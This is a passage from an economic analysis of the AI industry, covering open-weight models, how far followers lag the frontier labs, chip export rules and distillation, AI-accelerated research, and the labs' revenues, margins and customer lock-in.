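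Garicano and Saa-Requejo think a model behind the frontier would be good enough for most work. For example, a tax authority could use existing models to look for signs of fraud, but even with a better model it would still have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal.

They also think the project is affordable. Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources, but private AI investment in all of China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $286 billion in the US. Brookings gives the same figures but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so it may make catching up look cheaper than it is. A shared model could also free up money at existing labs. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) suggested that firms such as Mistral and Cohere could move up to 70 per cent of their spending on initial training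 to specialised models and distribution.

Others want a multinational project to be more ambitious. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes strategic bets on frontier development. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would begin with open weights but close its models as they became more capable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would keep their project's models open by default.

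In a comment on their essay, a CERN for AI co-author doubted any strategy that relied on open models. The co-author thought Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the gap widened, the shared model would do less to hold down prices. If the leading lab's model improved until its work on the task was worth $20, while the shared model's work was worth only $12, the lab could charge $9 instead of $4.

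Another reader asked why Europe should spend heavily to compete in a market that, by the essay's own forecast, will be unprofitable, when it could instead support companies that build on cheap American models. This is a strong objection to a business plan, but a coalition that wants cheap AI for its whole economy does not need to profit from the model itself.

The objection is stronger while someone else provides the same protection for free. If a free Chinese model already does the task well enough to be worth $8 to a buyer, a shared model worth $7 does not lower the price. The shared model would be useful only if the Chinese model became unavailable or buyers did not trust it. Some users outside China already worry that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's views, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026).

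### The facts that would decide it

Most of the benefits of open weights depend on someone continuing to train good models and give them away. Chinese labs now do much of this. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a US government commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But frontier training is expensive, and Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes speculation that Chinese companies will soon need the revenue that closed models bring. The Chinese government has also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best open models. Users could keep their old copies, but these would fall further behind newer models.

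The price argument also holds only if open models stay close to the frontier on the tasks buyers care about. Frazier's argument holds only if customers recognise a safer model and pay for it. The security argument holds only if defenders gain more than attackers from the same tools and adopt them in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on their expectation that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier general-purpose technologies. They concede that if this expectation is wrong, open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course could stop later releases but could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

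## How far the leading labs are ahead, and whether the gap will last

The case for a clear lead and the case for open models both depend on how far ahead the leading labs are. Most published estimates of the lead fall between two and eight months. The estimates differ because people compare different developers, use different tests and set different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

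### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a given score and the follower's model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release.

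By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and nobody had released a better open-weight model. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, then drops. Measuring it only on release days therefore gives a lower figure than averaging it over the whole year.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using its own index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and counts back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averages these daily lags. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.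 This rule, which favours open models, gives an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. The lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the frontier model's.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own scores suggested. Jinju Hong of Digital Today reported that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and that the model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

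### The top labs, the open models and China

The top labs are very close together. In Epoch AI's scores for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark with 155.1. By these figures, Anthropic and Meta were each about two months behind. Google had passed Opus 4.7's score 56 days before its release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had passed Muse Spark's score 62 days before its release. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain. Google took first place in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again in March.

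To measure competition, the OECD counts the developers whose models offer the best quality available at their price. It found that the number had risen from two to eight in three years, though a developer typically stays in this group for only a few months. Buyers therefore have more good options, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has caught up with the leader, because a developer can join the group with a cheap model of middling quality.

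Behind the top labs, the gaps are wider.

| Follower | Lag behind the frontier | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 3 months on average | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
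| Best Chinese model | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |

The comparisons for open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. China's average lag is longer partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule for it, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The average also includes the 14 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the first Chinese model to surpass it. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

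Open models may lag the leading labs by more than four months. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### What public scores leave out

A lab can use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. It also calculates that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. Ergo was therefore about six months behind Anthropic's best public model, but if Mythos was already as capable in February as Fable 5 was in June, Ergo was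 more than nine months behind Anthropic's best private one. The nine-month figure somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, since Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before releasing it.

Benchmarks can mislead too, because a developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble the public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. The choice of test also matters. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, but it beat Fable 5 on the coding, research and office tasks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. An average over many tasks can also hide a shorter or longer lag in one ability, such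 as finding security flaws.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how a trailing lab reached its level. A lab that trains its models on answers from Claude or ChatGPT, a method called distillation, may be only a few months behind but unable to make the same progress alone. The gap could widen quickly if the leading labs found a way to stop the copying.

### Why followers have kept catching up

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that has repeated three times. A frontier lab develops a new method, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Other labs work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. This happened first with larger models, then with models that reason at length before answering, and most recently with agents that write software and use computers.

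Researchers have found that each time open models caught up, they took about half as long as the time before. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the early GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which many people consider the first reliable agent.

This result rests on only three cycles, though, and depends on which model starts each one. If the third began with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, the catch-up time was six months, well over half of eight and a half months. A follower that matches the first model of a cycle still hasn't matched the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the third cycle, compared with every 120 days during the second. Followers may therefore be matching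 each advance faster while staying about as far behind, which would fit Epoch's averages of three and then four months.

New companies have also been able to reach the frontier by spending heavily. Korinek and Vipra point to Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Its rise shows that the frontier was open to anyone able and willing to spend enough, but it is weaker evidence about companies with less money.

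Secrecy has slowed the spread of methods but not stopped it. Most labs published how they designed their models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after which competition led them to stop. Distillation gets around some of this secrecy by training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require knowing how the other model was built. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using distillation in increasingly sophisticated ways. This could undercut American limits on chip sales, since a developer that copies a stronger model's abilities needs to discover less for itself.

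### Training costs, chips and user data

As training becomes more expensive, fewer labs can afford to stay at the frontier unless earnings grow at least as fast. Suppose all the labs together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each has to spend $10 billion a year to keep up. The market can support six labs. If the cost of keeping up triples to $30 billion while earnings only double to $120 billion, it can support four. If earnings instead quadruple to $240 billion, it can support eight. Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether the required investment or the expected profits would rise faster. They feared that AI would develop like the early internet platforms, where many companies lost money for years before one or a few survivors took the market and raised prices.

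Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Spending on computing power for frontier training had been growing about threefold a year, so if these trends continue, the market could support more labs. But most of this revenue went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can spend it on chips that smaller rivals can't afford.

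The largest technology companies can also outspend almost anyone. According to the OECD, the five largest in the US made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. That favours labs that belong to one of these companies or partner closely with one. Computing power also helps a lab hire, because researchers want to work where they can train the best models.

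User data probably matters less. Conversations with users give a lab material for training its next model, which could attract more users and so produce more data. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this will determine which lab leads, because such data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if each extra batch of data improves a model much less than the one before, a company that is behind can benefit more from new data than the leader.

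### When AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", which could matter much more than user data. A lab whose internal models are better at programming and research can build its next model faster, and that model then speeds up the work further. The leader could keep extending its lead, as long as each advance was not too much harder than the last. In their earlier paper, they thought that even models with a modest ability to improve themselves could make a leader's advantage last, although the leader would have to invest still more to keep it.

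From August to October 2026, staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

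The benchmark evidence behind the estimate is less clear. Anthropic's models gained points on a version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other labs do. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to messier work without clear right answers.

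METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could copy part of what has made it faster.

The feedback loop appears to have started, but it widens Anthropic's lead only if AI speeds up Anthropic's research more than its rivals'. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs also use AI in their research, and AI already generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024.

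Suppose the leading lab gains one point of ability a month and a follower is four points, or four months, behind. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower does not, after a year the follower is 16 points and eight months behind. If both double their speed, the follower is still four points behind, but its lag falls to two months because the leader now covers four points in that time. Faster research everywhere would therefore shorten the lead in months even if the difference in ability stayed the same. A leader that wanted to stop for safety work would have less time before the follower caught up.

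### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Chinese labs have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for supplying large amounts of such computing power to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both measures as attacks on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Each measure makes the other more effective, because distillation lets a lab manage with fewer chips.

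Distillation safeguards had already helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release it in November, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

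Longer intervals between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. If Moonshot released a model every six months that was two months behind on its first day, its lag would climb from two months to eight before each new release and average five. With a year between releases, the lag would climb to fourteen months and average eight. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese labs released models in between. CAISI observed in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier, but the new rule applies to all of them.

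Chinese labs may find ways around part of the problem. Days after the rule took effect, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size thanks to a new design. Brookings expected export controls to encourage this sort of efficiency gain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) predicts that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Nobody can test such predictions yet, because Moonshot released its best model before the rule came into force.

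### What to expect, and for how long

Over the next six months or so, the top American labs will probably stay within a few months of one another, since they have repeatedly overtaken each other and the new restrictions don't affect them. Chinese models will probably fall further behind, given the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot, and so will open models, since the best of these are Chinese. But American open models limit how far behind the open frontier can fall. If Chinese labs published nothing more and the overall frontier kept moving at its recent pace, Amazon or another American developer could overtake Kimi K3.1 Pro within a few months, leaving the best open model perhaps half a year behind the overall frontier.

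On balance, the evidence weakly suggests that the gap between the few labs with the most computing power and everyone else will widen over the next one or two years. Those labs have the revenue to buy more chips, and they will have the best internal models to help with research. Leaks, distillation and new training methods could still offset these advantages, as they have since 2023. There is much less reason to expect one of the top labs to leave the others behind, because several of them have money, chips and capable models.

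Past catch-up times are a poor guide to the longer term because they come from a period when people did most of the research and could move between labs, taking what they knew with them. If AI comes to do nearly all of the work, a lead of two months could become permanent, or every lab with enough chips could make the same discoveries within weeks. The outcome depends on how quickly new advances become harder to find and how much of the leader's progress others can copy. Nobody has measured either for research that AI does largely by itself.

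## Who earns the money: labs, chipmakers, software firms or customers

A lab can be at the frontier and still lose money. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its running costs were $567 million higher, leaving it with an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed these figures because it planned to sell shares to the public, and we can use its filings to trace where customers' money goes.

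### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue that quarter. Based on totals from Sacra, which researches technology companies, 58 cents went to computing power and infrastructure. Another 12 cents was an accounting charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, and the remaining 33 cents went to everything else, including salaries.

Much of the 58 cents goes to data centre owners, who in turn pay chipmakers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar it receives as net profit, based on figures in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). If 30 of Anthropic's 58 cents reached Nvidia, for example, Nvidia would make a profit of about 17 cents on each dollar of Anthropic's sales, while Anthropic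 would lose 3 cents. The real split is uncertain, partly because Anthropic also uses Amazon's own chips.

Anthropic made a profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) credits the profit to rapid revenue growth. OpenAI had lower revenue and much larger losses. Dina notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the two labs' figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

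| Company and quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Operating loss of about $1.7 billion | Williams; loss calculated from MarketWatch |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Operating profit of $974 million | Nolan |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $567 million | Nolan |
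| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion | Dina |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Dina |
| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Xinhua |

Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter by its own adjusted figures, which leave out pay in shares and the charity charges. OpenAI made an adjusted loss of $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

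Nvidia's profit in one quarter was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so that profit can't have come only from what those labs' customers pay. Nvidia sells mostly to companies that are building data centres ahead of demand. They fund this with money from investors and older businesses such as online advertising. If these companies stopped building, Nvidia's profit would fall even if people went on using AI as much as before.

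Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. Demand had outgrown the capacity it had reserved, so owners of spare chips took part of the gain from that demand. Price competition cost Anthropic less, with lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reducing its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the same period, helped by what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts".

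### Serving one model while training the next

A lab can make money on every model and still lose money as a company. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model, which the next year brings in $2 billion more than it costs to run. The model has made a $1 billion profit, but if the lab also spends $2.4 billion that year training a successor, it ends the year $400 million down. That increase in training costs is realistic. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

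The margin on serving a model is the share of revenue left after paying to run it for customers. Anthropic's is hard to work out because its reported computing costs also cover other work, such as training. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter, which implies that Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on serving customers. The company later reported only $5.6 billion for all its computing and infrastructure. Either the margin estimate was too low, or serving customers has other large costs, such as the share of sales that cloud partners keep.

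Anthropic's customers therefore paid, on average, at least twice the cost of the computing power that served them. This is far from Bertrand's result, in which price falls to marginal cost. The labs' losses come largely from spending to stay competitive, so they are not proof that tokens already sell at cost.

A lab can't stop training new models and keep its profit margin, because its rivals would catch up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors, and by 1980 it needed a rescue, even though its chief engineer had won the Nobel prize the year before.

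As of the end of September 2026, Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Half is due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. According to MarketWatch's breakdown, $70 billion is due by September 2027, which leaves about $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. If computing continued to take 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to cover this, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. This estimate is rough because some of the money will buy equipment that lasts for years.

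A shortage of computing power now protects the labs' prices, but these commitments, which are meant to end the shortage, could make price competition worse. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent, by value, of the $630 billion in contracts described in its first public filing. If demand disappoints, it will have to pay for chips it doesn't need. Serving one more customer on them will cost very little extra, so any lab in that position would rather sell tokens cheaply than leave its chips idle.

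### Why buyers pay more for closed models

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) study how buyers choose between models, which company accounts don't show. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and matched each model to its score on Artificial Analysis' index of ability. They also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to see how individual firms divided their use between models.

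Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis compared the prices of 152 models, holding ability and several other features constant. Because they measured price on a logarithmic scale, their estimate of about −2 for open models means that an open model costs about *e*⁻², or 14 per cent, of what a comparable closed one does. In their 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, they give the discount as about 90 per cent.

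Buyers have not abandoned closed models, as they would have done if models were commodities. Demirer and colleagues describe the open models' share of tokens as "consistently below 30%", but in their own data it was 25 per cent in January 2025, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent again in December. Nagle and Yue (2025), who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models accounted for 80 per cent of tokens on average despite costing six times as much.

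This is hard to explain if models are already a commodity. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss important differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about open models' privacy, reputation or customer support. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an essay on their findings, concludes that buyers care about far more than measured intelligence.

The cost of people's time probably explains part of why customers pay more for closed models. A programmer whose time costs $60 an hour might have a job done for $1 by a closed model or for 10 cents by an open one. The closed model is the better buy if it saves the programmer one minute of corrections. When the work is valuable and the model's price is low, a quality advantage too small for a benchmark to detect can justify paying ten times as much.

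*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post from mid-2026, puts open models' share of OpenRouter tokens at 69 per cent. But if closed models still cost six times as much per token on average, open models would bring in only 27 per cent of the revenue. Closed labs could lose most of the routine work to open models and still collect most of the money.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, estimates that it handles about 2 per cent of the tokens used worldwide. Many of its customers are app developers and start-ups, who can change models easily and should be among the first to treat them as commodities. Yet even they paid a large premium for closed models in 2025.

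Labs seldom cut the price of a closed model once it is on sale. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open ones. Labs compete instead by releasing better models at similar prices. The lowest price for a model as able as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that developers paid per token stayed roughly level in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. A lab can hold its prices this way only while it keeps producing better models.

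### How easily customers leave

The leading labs on OpenRouter changed places often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. A large share of the token market therefore does little to guarantee future income.

However, some of this turnover was between models from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while Google's and OpenAI's models lost little usage. Demirer and colleagues could only compare usage before and after the release, so other events may have affected the result. Still, the pattern suggests that many customers upgrade with their existing supplier instead of choosing afresh each time.

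The Azure records also support this. More than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Among those that used several in June 2025, most used one for more than 90 per cent of their work. Most of the widely used models on Azure then were OpenAI's, so these records can't show how readily a firm would switch labs.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when price falls by 1 per cent. They compared companies that host the same open model on the same day and found an elasticity of 1.11. A host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens, so its revenue rises by only about 1 per cent, and it has to pay for processing the extra tokens.

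In Bertrand's model, the host that cut its price would take every customer. The much smaller response suggests that hosts of identical models have some pricing power, perhaps because they differ in speed and reliability. But they probably have less than an elasticity of 1.11 implies. A seller facing a constant elasticity ε maximizes profit when (*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/ε, where *p* is price and *c* is marginal cost. For 1.11, that means charging about ten times marginal cost. The measured response is probably small because many customers take weeks or months to react to a price change, and a comparison of daily sales misses them.

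This elasticity compares only hosts of the same model, so it doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic would lose to OpenAI by raising its prices. It does suggest that if everyone cut prices at once, the industry's total revenue would probably fall in the short run. Some of the customers that one host gains by cutting its prices come from other hosts, so demand across the whole market must respond less than demand for a single host. Over several years, demand could respond much more, as firms find new uses for cheap AI.

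### Chip suppliers on one side, implementers on the other

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chipmakers and organisations that use AI to keep most of its value. Labs' customers can switch supplier by changing a setting, while the labs' own suppliers each dominate their layer of the supply chain. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but they don't need to use the same AI model as their friends. Open-weight models also limit what labs can charge. In May 2026, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

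The labs' suppliers are much harder to replace. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. AI chips took up 9 per cent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production processes in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite forecasts of 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have reserved capacity under multi-year contracts, which newcomers can't match in a reasonable time.

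TSMC and Nvidia could charge even more than they do. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies ration their output and keep prices below what buyers would pay because they want the AI market to grow and bring them more revenue later. Part of the extra profit from scarcity then goes to companies that hold a supply contract and can rent out the chips at the market price.

Events since May have supported this half of the argument. Nvidia's profits have roughly doubled in a year, and Anthropic lost its second-quarter profit largely to the cost of extra computing power. But the labs have done better than the argument might suggest. Anthropic had expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter and made $974 million.

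The other half of the argument is that organisations that use AI well will keep much of the surplus, because reorganising work is harder than buying a model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite as a warning the $27 billion the US government spent on digitising hospital records from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records.

But however difficult AI is to implement, an organisation that does it well keeps the surplus only while its rivals can't copy it, or if it faced little competition to begin with. If one insurer learns to process claims at half the cost, its profits rise. Once every insurer can do this, competition between them passes the saving on to policyholders, just as competition between labs passes savings on to insurers. It is too early to test this part of the forecast, since AI agents still do only a small percentage of the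 work in nearly all business functions.

### From selling tokens to keeping customers

Narayanan and Kapur agree that competition will push token prices towards cost, but they expect the labs to respond by selling something else. They base this partly on the history of six industries that needed enormous investment. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecommunications and airlines), most of the value went to customers or to businesses that used the infrastructure. Telecom companies increased their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years during the late 1990s. Prices then collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 per cent of their revenue as profit.

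Cloud computing and chip manufacturing avoided low profits. Cloud companies charged customers for moving data out and offered services that worked only on their own systems, while TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. These two industries are also the most similar to AI in their technology and customers, so the history is weaker evidence for low profits than the count of four industries to two suggests. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms to regulation rather than competition. If he is right, those three industries are poor evidence of what an unregulated AI industry would earn.

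Narayanan and Kapur also argue that labs can't make up for thin margins by selling more. They assume that the industry has to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years at a net profit margin of 5 per cent. Recovering $4 trillion would take $800 billion of profit a year, which would require annual sales of $16 trillion. Recovering $8 trillion would require annual sales of $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's economic output.

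The division is correct, but the calculation counts the investment twice. Net profit is what remains after a company deducts all its costs, including depreciation, which spreads the cost of chips and buildings over the years the company uses them. A company with a 5 per cent net margin has therefore already paid for its investment out of revenue.

A corrected calculation needs an assumption about other costs. If electricity, staff and everything else took half of revenue, revenue *R* would have to cover $0.8 trillion of depreciation, 0.5*R* of other costs and 0.05*R* of profit. *R* would then be 0.8/0.45, or about $1.8 trillion a year, and the larger investment would require $3.6 trillion. These figures are a ninth of the originals but still far above the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which was $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion a year.

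The labs therefore have good reason to look for profit beyond selling tokens, and Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways to make it hard for customers to leave, besides an assistant's accumulated memory. Contracts can give discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend. Employees can get used to one product and forget how to work without it. Some users grow attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. The strongest lock-in might come from digital workers, which are agents embedded in a company's teams. Narayanan and Kapur compare such an agent to an employee who "effectively cannot be fired".

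Lock-in can earn a lab as much as a better model would. Suppose a company uses one lab's assistant to check 100,000 contracts a year, and moving to another lab would cost it $200,000 in staff time and lost records. Even if a rival offers an identical model at cost, the first lab can charge up to $2 per contract above cost before switching pays for itself within a year. In the earlier example of a $10 contract check, a lab needed a better model to earn that $2.

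But the labs can foresee this profit and will compete for it. A lab that expects to earn $200,000 from a customer once it is locked in has reason to offer up to $200,000 in discounts to win that customer. The discounts may then offset much of what the customer later overpays. Some of the labs' current price cuts and cheap subscriptions may be such discounts. Lock-in is most profitable when customers don't anticipate it, or when few labs remain to compete for them.

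There is little evidence yet of how well labs can keep their customers. According to Tully, Anthropic had 950 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 by its first public filing. Most of these customers are too new to show how hard it would be for a competitor to win them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that labs can hold on to customers, because companies keep their own data and usually forbid labs to train on it. Large companies can also insist, before they sign, that a product's memory be portable.

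Established software firms may be better placed than the labs to profit from lock-in. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that companies already pay for, and Google can do the same with Gemini. Much of the information an assistant needs is already in systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade customers to pay for something new, and they often rent computing power from the companies they compete with.

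Start-ups that build applications on other companies' models gain from cheap tokens, but a lab or a large software firm may copy a successful product. In a journal article quoted by the blog *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues describe such applications as still "in their infancy, except for a few industries". It is not yet clear who will control the market for them.

### If one lab's lead keeps growing

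Both forecasts of low profits from tokens assume that several labs stay closely matched. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to pull ahead of the others by "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

A lab whose lead kept growing could earn more on each task as the gap between its work and its nearest rival's widened, without needing to lock customers in. If its model could design a drug or a chip that no other model could, the lab could charge almost the full value of the design. It might also bargain down the price of the chips it buys, because chipmakers would have fewer other large buyers.

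Narayanan and Kapur consider a breakaway of this kind highly implausible. Garicano and Saa-Requejo are less certain. They point out that Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches, and they think something similar could happen in programming. They see self-improving AI as the extreme case.

METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up fits the idea of a compounding lead, but the company's finances so far do not. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter, about the same as OpenAI's, and its adjusted profit margin fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks its models had lost ground in practical quality. But a few months of sales can't rule out a lab pulling ahead later, especially if it keeps its most capable models for its own research.

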